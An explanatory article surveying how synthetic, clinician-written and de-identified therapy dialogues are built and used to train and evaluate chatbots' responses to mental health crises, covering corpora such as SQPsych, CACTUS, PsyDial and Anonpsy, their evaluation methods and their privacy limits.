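# Synthetic and de-identified therapy dialogues for training and testing mental health safety behaviour

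## What these dialogues are and why they are made

Synthetic and de-identified therapy dialogues are written conversations between a person in distress and a helper. Developers collect them to teach AI systems how to respond to someone in crisis, and to test whether the systems do so. Language models write some of these conversations, and mental health professionals write or act others. The rest began as real exchanges, for instance with a counsellor or a crisis line, with identifying details since removed or replaced.

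Demand for these dialogues comes from people using general-purpose chatbots for their mental health. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) cites a survey in which 3 in 10 American adults used digital tools, including chatbots, for this purpose. Some of these people are in a mental health crisis, which *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025) defines as an acute, time-sensitive state of severe distress or raised risk that may call for urgent support. A person can be in crisis without having a diagnosis, or live with depression for years without being in crisis. The paper classifies crises into six kinds, one of which is suicidal ideation, meaning thoughts of ending one's life that range from a passive wish not to exist to active planning.

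### What a system should do

Safety behaviour is what a system does when a user may be at risk. It consists of recognising the risk, responding supportively, withholding harmful help and escalating. Escalating means guiding the person towards human help, such as a crisis line, a clinician, emergency services or someone they trust.

Distress can be hard to recognize because people often express it indirectly or in metaphor, and stigma leads some to disguise it, as *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) points out. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues tested five language models on 2,046 messages and found that several responded fairly reliably to explicit disclosures, but all handled indirect or ambiguous signals poorly. Sometimes the warning is only apparent across several messages. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes requests that look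 ordinary unless they are read alongside what the user wrote earlier, possibly in a separate conversation.

OpenAI conceded in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. ChatGPT might correctly name a hotline when a user first mentioned suicidal intent but, many messages later, give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. Developers therefore want long, complete dialogues as well as single messages paired with good replies.

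Withholding harmful help means declining to give information or assistance that would make it easier for the person to come to harm. It does not have to end the conversation. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse the unsafe part of a request, answer what it safely can, acknowledge the person's feelings and steer them towards help. Anthropic wants its model Claude to respond with empathy and be honest about its limits as an AI.

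Escalation can mean naming a crisis line or alerting someone the user knows. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults nominate a friend or relative in advance. If an automated system later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact, and trained staff review the situation, which OpenAI aims to do in under an hour. If the staff share the concern, the contact receives a short message with no chat details. Setup may be the weak point, since Chatterjee (2026) reported in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that someone in crisis could struggle with it.

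A system that refuses to discuss suicide at all withholds harmful help but offers almost nothing else. It also shuts out people who may have told nobody, and makes it harder for them to speak up. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), which includes a survey of 202 people with recent mental health problems, found that they turned to AI mostly because telling another person felt burdensome, and less because care was out of reach.

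A refusal with a phone number is better, though perhaps not by much. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who died by suicide in 2025, had confided in ChatGPT for months while her therapist, parents and closest friend did not know how serious things were. According to NPR, ChatGPT recommended the 988 crisis line to her, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that someone with suicidal intent needs a connection to a person trained in assessing risk. One case cannot show what a better reply would have achieved, but this one illustrates why developers want examples of the whole exchange, including what to say after giving the hotline number.

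### Why real conversations are scarce

Real crisis conversations are hard to use as teaching material because therapists owe their clients confidentiality, and much of what makes a transcript useful is also private. A client can agree to let researchers use a session, but a person in the middle of a crisis is badly placed to weigh the request, and the partners, parents and colleagues they mention have no say. Often no transcript exists, because most therapists keep notes and do not record their sessions. In *Note2Narr*, a project on screening Chinese university students for mental health problems, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) worked from counsellors' brief notes instead of the conversations themselves, citing privacy and ethical constraints.

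Companies that run chatbots, by contrast, receive real conversations from their users every day. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported from leaked internal documents that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that those chats can include sensitive personal information. Many users would be unhappy to learn who can read their chats. University researchers and smaller developers mostly cannot see such logs, so the shortage is partly due to a lack of access.

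Even with the logs in hand, crisis messages are hard to find. The best-known estimates come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October 2025:

| Sign in the conversation | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit indicators of potential planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit indicators of ideation or intent) |
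| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

At 0.05%, a researcher who drew 10,000 messages at random would expect about five that touch on suicide.

These figures are less precise than they look. OpenAI calls them an initial analysis that may change substantially as its definitions and methods develop, and warns that later measurements may not be comparable. The categories overlap because one user can show several signs. The two suicide figures also measure different things, since the share of users is based only on explicit signs.

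The deeper difficulty is that messages showing signs of suicidal ideation are rare, so most of a detector's flags can be wrong even if it rarely misjudges a message. If 500 in every million messages show such signs, and a detector catches 90% of those (its recall) while wrongly flagging 1% of the others, it will flag 450 messages correctly and 9,995 wrongly. Fewer than one flag in twenty will be correct (its precision). OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall, and small changes in how it measures can shift the estimates noticeably.

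No newer figure has replaced these. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million but did not revise the percentages, and neither did the company's two posts on the subject in May. In August NPR still multiplied the old 0.15% by 900 million to get 1.35 million people a week. That estimate depends on the share having held steady while the number of users grew and the model changed, which nobody outside OpenAI can check.

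Public test sets have the same gap. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) examined the questions in existing tests of health AI and found suicidal ideation in 73 of them, or 0.39%. Of those 73, 62 came from forum posts and only nine from conversational tests, the format closest to how people use chatbots.

### Where the dialogues come from

A synthetic dialogue is a conversation written wholly or partly by a language model. It costs little, and developers can generate as many examples as they need of any situation, including those that occur only once in thousands of real chats. A language model can also act as a simulated user in a live conversation, playing a person with a given history and level of risk so that developers can test a chatbot over many turns. The weakness of synthetic dialogues is that they may not portray a case accurately. Chen and colleagues warn that a model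 left to write freely may introduce symptoms that do not belong, for example by turning a case of mild anxiety into one of suicidal ideation.

In a clinician-written dialogue, mental health professionals write or act out one or both sides of the conversation. They know what a good response looks like, but the work takes up their time, and they still have to imagine the person in crisis.

The remaining source is real transcripts that have been de-identified. De-identification removes or replaces details that could reveal who is speaking, and some countries set a legal standard for it. Names and phone numbers are easy to remove. Indirect identifiers, which single someone out only in combination, are harder. Many people could say "I'm a vet", but probably only one could say "I'm the only vet on the island, and my brother rowed at the Olympics". Re-identification means working out who a person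 in a de-identified transcript is. Deleting every indirect identifier would prevent this, but it would also remove much of what the person was upset about.

In practice, datasets mix real and synthetic material. Chen and colleagues used language models to expand real notes on 224 students into 981 counselling dialogues with invented details added, and another model checked each exchange against the notes. The dialogues are synthetic but based on real students' problems, which reduces the privacy concerns without removing them.

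### One exchange, three uses

Developers use these conversations in three ways, and an invented example shows how they differ. A user writes: "I've found a good home for the cat and the rent's paid up to March. Funny how calm I feel. Can you help me write to my sister, so she knows where everything is?" Together, the settled affairs, the sudden calm and the letter could point to suicidal ideation, even though the user doesn't mention death and a chatbot would normally grant the request at once.

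**Training the model's replies.** The developer pairs the message with a reply the model should imitate, such as: "I can help you write to her. First I want to ask about something. You've found the cat a home, sorted the rent, and you feel calm. Sometimes people do this when they're thinking about ending their life. Is that true for you? If it is, I'd like you to talk to someone tonight. In the US you can call or text 988 at any hour. Could you ring your sister now?" The developer then fine-tunes an existing model, which means training it further, on many such pairs to make replies of this kind more likely. OpenAI had clinicians write ideal responses to mental health prompts as part of retraining ChatGPT.

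**Training a separate risk detector.** The developer stores each message with a label, such as "suicidal ideation, indirect", instead of a reply, and trains a second program to assign these labels. The dataset also needs messages that resemble signs of a crisis but aren't, such as "I've found a good home for the cat and the rent's paid up to March. Lisbon on Friday!", labelled "no crisis". The detector does not talk to the user, but it can block a bad reply or send a conversation to human reviewers.

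A model that is good at sorting messages into crisis categories is not necessarily good at answering them. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues compared three models at sorting and found that OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini agreed most closely with human experts. But when they tested five models as chatbots replying to such messages, gpt-4o-mini gave markedly more unsafe answers than the best model.

A missed detection can also mean that no human ever hears of the risk, even if the chatbot replies well. In October 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new teen accounts linked to a parent's, and that no alert arrived. OpenAI disputes what this proves, saying that alerts can take hours to become active after accounts are linked and that most of the tests may have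 ended before then, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters. The testers replied that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough.

**Testing.** The message now comes with a rubric, a list of criteria against which someone marks whatever the chatbot answers:

1. The reply asks directly and without judgement whether the user is thinking about suicide.
2. The reply does not draft the letter before the user has answered.
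3. The reply offers at least one specific route to human help.

The response "I can't help with that. If you're struggling, call 988" meets the second and third criteria but fails the first. A dismissive reply can therefore meet two of the three criteria, so the score depends heavily on which criteria the clinicians choose and how they weight them. The developer must also keep test items out of the training data, or a good score may show only that the model was trained on the answers.

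Marking thousands of replies by hand is slow, so developers often use an LLM judge, a language model that marks conversations against a rubric. They check its reliability by comparing its marks with those of experts, often using kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa is (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two raters agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance.

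Agreement between clinicians can look much weaker after correcting for chance. OpenAI reports that its clinicians agreed with one another on 71–77% of judgements about whether a response was desirable. If two clinicians agree on 74% of responses and each approves half of them, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and kappa, which corrects for this, is 0.48. If each approves 80%, chance agreement rises to 68% and kappa falls to 0.19. OpenAI does not report which case is closer to the truth. An LLM judge that copies such experts also reproduces their disagreements.

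All three uses are exposed to distribution shift, a difference between the data a model is trained or tested on and the data it meets in use. For example, a real student typing to a chatbot may not write like a student whom a language model has made up from a counsellor's notes. Chen and colleagues trained programs to predict students' mental health problems from their synthetic dialogues. These programs scored up to 0.739, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, against 0.604 for programs that used the students' original structured profiles. They describe the result as evidence of patterns that a program can learn within synthetic narratives, and say the method must be validated on outside data before it is used in practice.

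## Counselling sessions written by language models: SQPsych

Most published corpora of synthetic therapy dialogue portray ordinary counselling sessions. SQPsych, short for Structured Questionnaire-based Psychotherapy, is a well-documented example. In *Roleplaying with Structure*, Vu, Tan and colleagues (2025) turned the questionnaire answers of 2,090 people in Germany into synthetic conversations between a client and a therapist, then trained small language models on them.

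The therapist in these conversations practises cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which people learn to notice unhelpful thoughts, check them against the evidence and try different behaviour. CBT suits this kind of project because it has named techniques and a recognised session order. Researchers can write both into a prompt, and clinicians can check whether the model followed them.

### From questionnaire to conversation

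The source records come from a psychiatric research cohort in Marburg and Münster. They cover 912 people with major depressive disorder and a comparison group of 1,178. Each record includes details such as age, education, employment and family history. It also includes scores from the Beck Depression Inventory (BDI), in which people rate their own symptoms, and from two other scales for depression and anxiety.

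Most of these entries are numbers, so a lookup table replaces each one with a phrase. For example, a 0 on the first BDI item becomes "I do not feel sad". Errors in this step can go unnoticed. Vu and colleagues' example profile lists the relative under twins in the family as "Grandpa's Murderous Side", apparently a mistranslation of the German for a maternal grandfather.

The resulting text goes to two instances of a language model, one playing the client and the other the therapist. The client's instructions are to stay consistent with the profile, use simple language and hesitate now and then. The therapist must greet the client and check their mood, set an agenda, work on a goal, ask for feedback, then summarise and set a date for the next session. It should also acknowledge the client's feelings, identify the thought behind them and ask questions that lead the client to re-examine it,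 keeping each turn under 64 words.

The therapist speaks first and the two alternate, each with access to the whole conversation so far. After at least 15 turns, the therapist can end the session by writing a special marker. A simple pattern-matching program then deletes redundant utterances and stray explanations. Vu and colleagues report no quality filter after that, so weak sessions stay in the corpus.

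The SQPsych algorithm gives both models the client's full profile, although the SQPsych paper describes them as working from different information, as a real client and therapist would. The therapist model therefore starts the session with the client's answer to every question, including the BDI item on suicidal thoughts. A chatbot gets no such profile of its users, and recognising risk largely means finding out what they have not yet said.

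### Patient data and open-weight models

Vu and colleagues ran the whole process with seven open-weight models, meaning models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own computers. The smallest was Google's Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, and the largest was Mistral Large, with 123 billion. The researchers had to use open-weight models because the access terms confine the records, even though they were already anonymised, to controlled, audited computers, which rules out sending them to a company such as OpenAI.

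Real data therefore entered the process as profiles and scores, and nobody in the cohort spoke any of the lines in the corpus. But a profile can combine an employment history, a living situation, the ages of siblings and a mother's illness, which can be indirect identifiers if the model includes them in the dialogue. Vu and colleagues released the dialogues publicly and had commercial models grade some of them, so the dialogues do leave the controlled computers. They do not report trying to re-identify anyone from the text.

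Each model wrote one conversation per person, which makes about 14,600 conversations and 540,000 utterances. The conversations are less varied than that total suggests, because all seven models wrote from the same 2,090 cases. The project page for *Roleplaying with Structure* lists 4,180 conversations for one model, QwQ, which is twice the expected number, and gives no reason.

### What the raters and benchmarks measured

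Experts scored only 35 conversations, five from each model. They gave up to two points for each of nine criteria, such as whether the therapist identified the client's key beliefs, paraphrased accurately, validated feelings and avoided repetition. Qwen2.5's conversations scored highest, at 16.4 out of 18, while those from Nemotron and QwQ averaged 13.3. Five conversations per model are too few to trust this ranking.

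A panel of four LLM judges gave the models much closer average scores, from 15.8 to 16.8, and ranked Nemotron second. Scores from two of the judges, GPT-4o and Gemini, correlated with the expert's at about 0.4, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Vu and colleagues call this correlation moderate and say that human oversight remains critical.

They then fine-tuned a copy of Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on each of the seven versions of the corpus and compared these models with other counselling models. One was CAMEL, which Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) had trained on an earlier synthetic corpus for *CACTUS*. Another was trained on Psych8k, a set of real counselling exchanges rewritten by GPT-4. The tests were CounselingBench, which has 1,612 questions from mock exams for American counsellors, and CBT-Bench, in which a model classifies distorted thoughts and the beliefs behind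 them. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall; a perfect score is 1.

| Test | Best SQPsych model | CAMEL | Psych8k model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling exam, direct answer | 0.484 | 0.301 | 0.455 |
| Counselling exam, reasoning first | 0.568 | 0.606 | 0.557 |
| Distorted thoughts | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.326 |
| Core beliefs, 3 types | 0.737 | 0.624 | 0.727 |
| Core beliefs, 19 types | 0.351 | 0.392 | 0.341 |

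The SQPsych column makes the project's results look slightly better than they are, because it takes the best of seven models on each test, and the margins over Psych8k are small. A bigger problem is that the comparison leaves out Llama 3 8B before fine-tuning. The results can therefore show that one counselling corpus is about as useful as another, but not that training on synthetic sessions improved the model.

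Clinicians' preferences were clearer. For each of 120 prompts designed to expose weaknesses in mental health support, three therapists compared the models' single replies. By majority vote, the SQPsych model trained on Gemma's conversations beat CAMEL by 67 to 38 and the Psych8k model by 44 to 29, and the rest were draws.

None of the nine expert criteria concerns crisis or escalation. The counselling exam covers intake and assessment, so some of its questions may touch on risk, but Vu and colleagues report no separate score for them. One expert criterion gives full marks for closing a session only if the therapist schedules the next one, so it could reward a therapist who offers a client in immediate danger an appointment next week instead of escalating. The project screened its raters for depression before they compared replies, and anyone who scored 5 or more on the questionnaire could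 not continue.

### Plans, phases and graphs

Other projects guide the model with different material, and they differ in how much of it comes from real patients.

CACTUS is an early large corpus of this kind. Lee and colleagues started with a public collection of negative thoughts invented by crowd workers, such as a woman's belief that she is a bad aunt because her nephews did not want to visit one weekend. GPT-3.5 expanded each thought into an intake form with a name, age, history and reason for seeking help, then chose suitable CBT techniques and drew up a therapy plan. GPT-4o wrote the session from the form and plan.

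Unlike SQPsych, CACTUS has a quality filter. Lee and colleagues discarded dialogues of the wrong length or format, then had GPT-3.5 score the rest on six items from a standard scale for rating CBT therapists. They kept only dialogues averaging at least 5 out of 6, which left 31,577, or 86% of the original number. They gave OpenAI's models no patient data, so Vu and colleagues' objection that earlier GPT-based methods violate privacy rules does not apply to CACTUS.

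A treatment manual can do the same job as a plan. BN, Sherrill and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand Voices of Trauma*, followed prolonged exposure therapy, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder in which clients deliberately relive a traumatic memory with a therapist's support until it distresses them less. A program drew 500 random client profiles, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a separate conversation for each of six phases:

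1. The therapist explains the exercise.
2. The client relives the memory.
3. The client rates their distress at intervals.
4. The therapist encourages them to continue.
5. The client describes their thoughts and feelings.
6. The two of them make sense of the memory.

This gives 3,000 conversations without using any real person's record. Random drawing also produces odd pairings, such as a survivor of a natural disaster whose session is about trauma at work. BN and colleagues defend these pairings by arguing that real clients bring several troubles to therapy. The seven therapists who read two of the full transcripts found the client's account detailed, but three judged the session not appropriate and the other four judged it only somewhat appropriate.

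*Graph2Counsel* (Mandal, Arnaout and colleagues, 2026) stays closest to real therapy. The researchers started from 76 transcripts of sessions with six patients at an American university clinic, who had consented to research use. From each transcript they derived a graph of the client's thoughts, emotions and behaviour. Each point is a psychological process, and arrows show which processes strengthen or weaken others. For example, fear of judgement might increase overthinking, while mindfulness might reduce it.

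GPT-4o then invented ten clients for every graph and wrote one session for each, giving 760 sessions. From a graph that included trouble adapting to new roles, it created both a 37-year-old chef settling into a new restaurant and a recently widowed father of 50 balancing work and family. The model also had a list of the techniques the real counsellor had used. An open-weight model had extracted these locally, so the transcripts never went to OpenAI, and clinicians checked every graph for identifying details before it was sent. The weakness is that the psychology of these 760 outwardly varied clients comes from only six people, one of whom supplied 16 of the 76 real sessions.

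### One model or two

In SQPsych, two model instances converse, while in the other three corpora a single model writes both sides as a script. Vu and colleagues argue that separate models give each speaker its own perspective, but they did not compare the resulting dialogues with scripts. Lee and colleagues made that comparison for CACTUS, and crowd workers found the scripts more natural.

Later evidence weakly supports the same conclusion. Mandal and colleagues had four clinicians rank matched sessions from four corpora, with 1 as the best rank. For conversational flow, Graph2Counsel averaged 1.48, CACTUS 2.00 and SQPsych 2.53. SQPsych did better than CACTUS on specific detail and the counsellor's competence. The corpora also differ in their models, prompts and source material, so the rankings cannot isolate the effect of using a script.

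For teaching safety behaviour, what the counsellor knows may matter more than natural flow. When a single model writes both parts, the counsellor's lines can draw on what the client is holding back, so the counsellor can reach the right question too easily. Using two models would solve this if the counsellor model received only the client's messages, but SQPsych also gives it the questionnaire.

The simulated clients are also too forthcoming. In early trials, Lee and colleagues found that the clients stated the facts in their profiles outright, sometimes in a psychologist's vocabulary, and readily agreed to whatever the counsellor suggested. Mandal and colleagues met the same problem and instructed their simulated clients to start with brief, surface-level answers and to resist suggestions at first. A counsellor trained on clients who explain themselves gets little practice at noticing indirect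 signs of crisis.

### How much crisis they contain

None of the four papers counts the dialogues that involve suicidal ideation, so we can judge only from what the researchers asked for and the examples they published. Judging from these, the corpora appear to be suited to teaching counselling technique and to contain little acute crisis, though each has different shortcomings.

Some SQPsych clients may well have suicidal thoughts, since the profiles include the BDI item on them and 912 of the people had a diagnosis of depression. But the therapist has no instructions for responding to such thoughts. In one dialogue that Vu and colleagues print, a client says that everything feels pointless and later that they are a burden to others. The therapist asks what evidence there is for this belief, a reply that the expert reviewer praised as a good reality check. Over seven replies, the therapist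 traces the belief to the client's family history, suggests a kinder reading and sets written homework, but never asks about suicide. This is competent CBT, but a chatbot that learned from it could treat a warning sign as a thinking error to correct.

AIMH ("AI for Mental Health"), the group that releases the SQPsych models, states in the model card for a closely related version that it must not serve as a crisis or emergency system. The group describes acute risk as out of scope and underrepresented in the data, and recommends adding safety guardrails and crisis resources to any interactive system.

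CACTUS deliberately excludes severe cases. Lee and colleagues aimed at mild depression and anxiety and advise against using their model, CAMEL, for anything worse. Their instructions include hopelessness as one of several ways a client with a negative attitude might resist therapy. Their own test suggests that such clients benefited least. GPT-4o estimated clients' emotions before and after a session, and by its estimates CAMEL reduced this group's negative emotions by only 0.10 points, compared with 0.48 for ordinary GPT-3.5.

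*Thousand Voices of Trauma* is the hardest case for the claim, because its clients are often in extreme distress. That distress is an intended part of the treatment, however, and is expected to fade by the end of the session. The ten possible client behaviours include nightmares, self-blame and substance abuse, but not suicidal ideation. The therapist is also prompted to keep the client engaged with the memory as distress rises, with phrases such as "Stay with it". This is sound practice in a planned exercise with a clinician present, but could be dangerous advice for someone alone with a chatbot. BN and colleagues intend their licence to prevent misuse in consumer products, yet they also suggest that chatbots trained on therapy conversations could offer anonymous support.

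Graph2Counsel is a partial exception. Its prompt instructs the counsellor to follow up remarks that could point to something more serious, for example by assessing suicidality when a client sounds hopeless. Under that instruction, the SQPsych therapist should have asked the client who felt like a burden about suicidal thoughts. However, the instruction doesn't cover escalation if the client says yes.

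The clinicians who ranked the sessions for Mandal and colleagues also marked any they considered unsafe:

| Corpus | What guides the session | Conversations | Marked unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQPsych | Questionnaire answers and CBT instructions | 2,090 per model | 1.0% |
| CACTUS | Intake form and therapy plan | 31,577 | 3.0% |
| *Thousand Voices of Trauma* | Random profile and six treatment phases | 3,000 | No safety rating |
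| Graph2Counsel | Graph, invented profile and counsellor's techniques | 760 | 0.5% |

The differences come from very few marks. Two clinicians judged each of 100 sets of sessions, so 0.5% is one mark out of 200, and CACTUS's 3% is six. The pairs agreed on safety in 91% of cases, which implies that for most of these marks, the other clinician in the pair disagreed. All four clinicians were co-authors of the Graph2Counsel paper.

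More importantly, "unsafe" here meant that the counsellor used harmful, dismissive or judgemental language, so a counsellor who was warm but never asked about suicide would pass. In a survey after the ranking, the clinicians said that some counsellors in the worst dialogues had failed to assess critical issues such as suicidality.

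## Real sessions partly rewritten: PsyDial, MentalChat16K and Anonpsy

A developer with access to real cases can keep part of each one and have a language model replace the rest. Graph2Counsel did this to a small extent, using the psychology of six real clients. PsyDial, MentalChat16K and Anonpsy keep more of the original, so there is more to disguise.

### PsyDial: real counsellors, invented clients

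Qiu and Lan (2025), in *PsyDial*, started from 2,382 text sessions on a Chinese counselling platform, averaging 38.7 turns. They reasoned that most of what could expose a client is in the client's own messages. They also knew of no program that could reliably find names and other sensitive details in counselling text. So they deleted the clients' side altogether and rebuilt it in four steps:

1. A search program compares everything the client wrote with 5,016 long posts from a public mental health forum and picks the three closest.
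2. The researchers blank out every client message. Two expert counsellors edit the counsellor's side, changing names and ages.
3. GPT-4o receives one of the forum posts as the client's background, along with the counsellor's side of the session, and fills in the blanks. It must leave the counsellor's words alone.
4. A language model looks for counsellor replies that now seem abrupt and rewrites them.

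Using each of the three posts in turn produced three versions of the corpus. Qiu and Lan applied the fourth step only to the version built on the closest posts, which produced PsyDial, with 2,382 dialogues averaging 37.8 turns. The finished corpus keeps only some of the counsellors' words, though people often describe the method as keeping them. It best preserves the length of each session and the order in which the counsellor took up topics.

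The fourth step is needed because a reply makes little sense once the message it answered has gone. Qiu and Lan print part of one session at each stage. In the original, the counsellor remarks that the client seems to feel hopeless (the Chinese is milder, closer to a feeling that there is no solution). GPT-4o filled the blank before this remark with a message from a client who has tried to change but is afraid of losing friends. The refining model then classed the remark as too negative and replaced it with a reassurance that such feelings are natural. Nothing in the printed extract suggests that this client was suicidal. But a counsellor who hears hopelessness should explore it, and the editing removed an example of a counsellor doing so.

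Writing the client's messages from the counsellor's replies may also make warning signs too obvious. Suppose a real client wrote "I've been giving my plants away", and the counsellor asked whether they were thinking of ending their life. GPT-4o would be given the question without the client's message, so it would probably write something that more plainly called for the question, such as "I don't want to be here any more". The training data would then lose the indirect sign. Qiu and Lan did not test for this.

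### What training on PsyDial did

Qiu and Lan fine-tuned the same small open-weight model, Qwen2.5 7B, on the real sessions and on each rewritten version. They tested the resulting models on 101 dialogues from counselling textbooks. GPT-4o scored the models' replies from 1 to 5 on eight skills, such as empathy and open questioning, and gave an overall score. For comparison, it also scored the textbook counsellors' own replies and those of a model trained on *CPsyCoun* (2024), a corpus of Chinese dialogues that a language model reconstructed from counselling reports.

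| Source of the replies | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Model trained on the real sessions | 3.38 |
| Models trained on new client messages and unrefined counsellor replies | 3.20–3.22 |
| Model trained on PsyDial | 3.55 |
| Model trained on CPsyCoun | 3.49 |
| Textbook counsellors | 3.42 |

The second row shows the effect of the mismatch. In head-to-head comparisons, the judge preferred the model trained on real sessions to each of these three about 62% of the time. Replacing only the clients' words made the data worse for training, even though every reply still came from a professional.

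Refining the replies more than made up for the loss, but it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from better counselling. Qiu and Lan found that LLM judges favour longer responses, and refinement lengthened the average counsellor message from 25.0 to 31.1 characters. Refinement replaced one "Mm-hmm, go ahead" with an expression of understanding followed by a question, although Qiu and Lan give phrases like "Mm-hmm" as examples of active listening by real therapists. The PsyDial model may rank above textbook counsellors simply because its replies are fuller. However, GPT-4o's preferences agreed fairly well with those of licensed counsellors, with a kappa of 0.67 over 3,000 comparisons. None of the eight skills covers recognising risk or escalating.

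Unlike the papers on the synthetic corpora, Qiu and Lan's paper reports counts of crisis-related topics. A language model labelled 133 of the real sessions and 116 of the PsyDial dialogues with "suicidal tendency", and 156 of the real sessions and 132 of the PsyDial dialogues with "self-harm tendency". About 5% of PsyDial therefore touches on suicide, which is a useful amount. The totals don't show whether the same sessions kept the label after rewriting, or whether the counsellor's response still fits.

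PsyDial lost much of the individual detail in the real sessions. The clients' side of its dialogues contains 21,723 different words, compared with 41,231 in the real sessions, although the total number of words is almost the same.

### How private the result is

To check privacy, experts compared 500 PsyDial dialogues with the sessions behind them and found no private content carried over. Even if they missed nothing, the full corpus could still contain about a dozen leaks. The result also depends on what the experts counted as private. The written guidelines treat everything a client discloses as confidential, including their emotional state. PsyDial deliberately preserves the topics of its sessions, so it could hardly pass if the guidelines were applied literally. Qiu and Lan do not report any attempt to re-identify a client.

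The printed session shows how material from the real client can survive the rewriting. The counsellor quotes the client's belief that everyone who appears in their life is necessary. Blanking the client's messages left that quotation in place, so GPT-4o had the invented client explain where the belief came from. The refined reply omits the quotation, but the invented client's explanation remains. This belief would not identify anyone, but a counsellor could just as easily repeat an unusual job or a family event. *Words Caught in the Heart* (2026), a paper on simulating therapy clients, describes PsyDial's method as reducing the exposure of source information. That description is safer than Qiu and Lan's statement that the corpus contains no user privacy.

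### MentalChat16K: condensed sessions beside synthetic ones

In *MentalChat16K*, Xu, Wei and colleagues (2025) combined 6,338 exchanges based on real sessions with 9,775 synthetic ones. They call the real part interview data, but the sessions were support conversations between behavioural health coaches and people caring for patients in palliative or hospice care.

The researchers had 378 transcripts of these sessions. A language model running on local computers condensed each page into one exchange between caregiver and coach, and people then checked the results. Each transcript produced about 17 exchanges on average.

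Besides removing names, this can change how the conversation unfolds. A page break can separate a worrying remark from the coach's question about it. If a caregiver takes ten minutes to admit that they can't go on, the condensed version may reduce this to one sentence, and the coach's patient questions to one composed answer. Such data can teach a chatbot what a coach might say to an exhausted caregiver, but not how a coach finds out that someone is at risk. When these caregivers mention death, they are also likely to mean someone else's, because most of them were facing that person's death.

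Xu and colleagues fine-tuned models on the real part, the synthetic part and both together. This comparison cannot isolate the value of real data, because the two parts also differ in size, subject and how a model produced the text. The real part, which a model paraphrased, covers the problems of one group of people. The synthetic part supplies 61% of the exchanges and extends the dataset to general counselling.

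### Anonpsy: changing the story around the symptoms

Lim and Kim (2026), in *Anonpsy*, worked on written psychiatric case histories instead of conversations. Their method tries to separate the facts that support a diagnosis from the life story that could reveal the patient. An invented case shows how it works:

> A 41-year-old ferry pilot comes to an outpatient clinic with his sister. Eight months ago he lost his licence after a collision that made the local news. Since then he has slept badly and enjoyed nothing. When he hears the harbour horn, he thinks the whole town blames him, feels ashamed and goes indoors. Sometimes he wishes he would not wake up. He has taken an antidepressant for six weeks.

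Removing his name would achieve little, since anyone in the town would recognise him.

First, a language model converts the text into a graph whose points are the diagnosis (here depression), the symptoms, the treatment, any past illnesses and the clinic visit. Arrows connect each symptom to its diagnosis and each treatment to what it treats. Times are counted from the visit, so the symptoms begin about 240 days before it and the antidepressant 42 days before. The model also splits the circumstances of each symptom into a situation, a thought, an emotion and a behaviour. For the pilot's shame, the situation is the horn, the thought is that the town blames him, the emotion is the shame itself and the behaviour is going indoors.

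Next, Anonpsy alters the parts that could identify him. It shifts his age within the limits the diagnosis allows and gives him another plausible job. It rewrites the circumstances of each symptom, starting with the most recent and working backwards, and rejects wording that stays too close to the original. If there were test scores, it would swap each for another in the same clinical range. It keeps the arrows, the timing and the basic facts of the visit, such as whether he came voluntarily.

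Finally, the model writes a new history from the altered graph:

> A 46-year-old warehouse supervisor attends an outpatient clinic with a relative. He has slept poorly and lost interest in things for eight months, since a stock audit went badly. When colleagues laugh in the canteen, he assumes they are discussing his mistake, feels ashamed and leaves. He sometimes wishes he would not wake up. He began an antidepressant six weeks ago.

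The rewritten case keeps the diagnosis, the timing and the passive suicidal ideation. But the supervisor's shame looks out of proportion to a bad audit, whereas the pilot's had an obvious cause. A psychiatrist could reasonably conclude that the supervisor has a different kind of problem, even while giving him the same diagnosis.

### What the psychiatrists judged

Lim and Kim tested Anonpsy on 90 published teaching cases, not on patient records. They compared it with a careful rewrite by the same language model without the graph. Five psychiatrists reviewed ten cases each. For each case, they read the original and then both disguised versions, without knowing which method had produced which. They rated the re-identification risk of each version from 1 (no risk) to 5 (very high). A 3 meant that a knowledgeable insider might suspect it was the same patient.

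Over the 50 paired ratings, Anonpsy's mean risk was 1.54 and the plain rewrite's was 2.80. No Anonpsy version scored above 3, and the psychiatrists picked the plain rewrite as closer to the original in 41 of the 50 pairs. When GPT-5 played the insider on all 90 cases, the gap was much smaller, with means of 1.66 for Anonpsy and 1.99 for the plain rewrite.

The psychiatrists rated resemblance to an original they had just read, so they could spot similarities more easily than a stranger could. But nobody tried to identify the person behind a disguised history, for example by combining it with outside information, and teaching cases have no patient records to link back to. The ratings are good evidence that Anonpsy disguises a story better than plain rewriting does, but they show little about how often someone could find a real patient.

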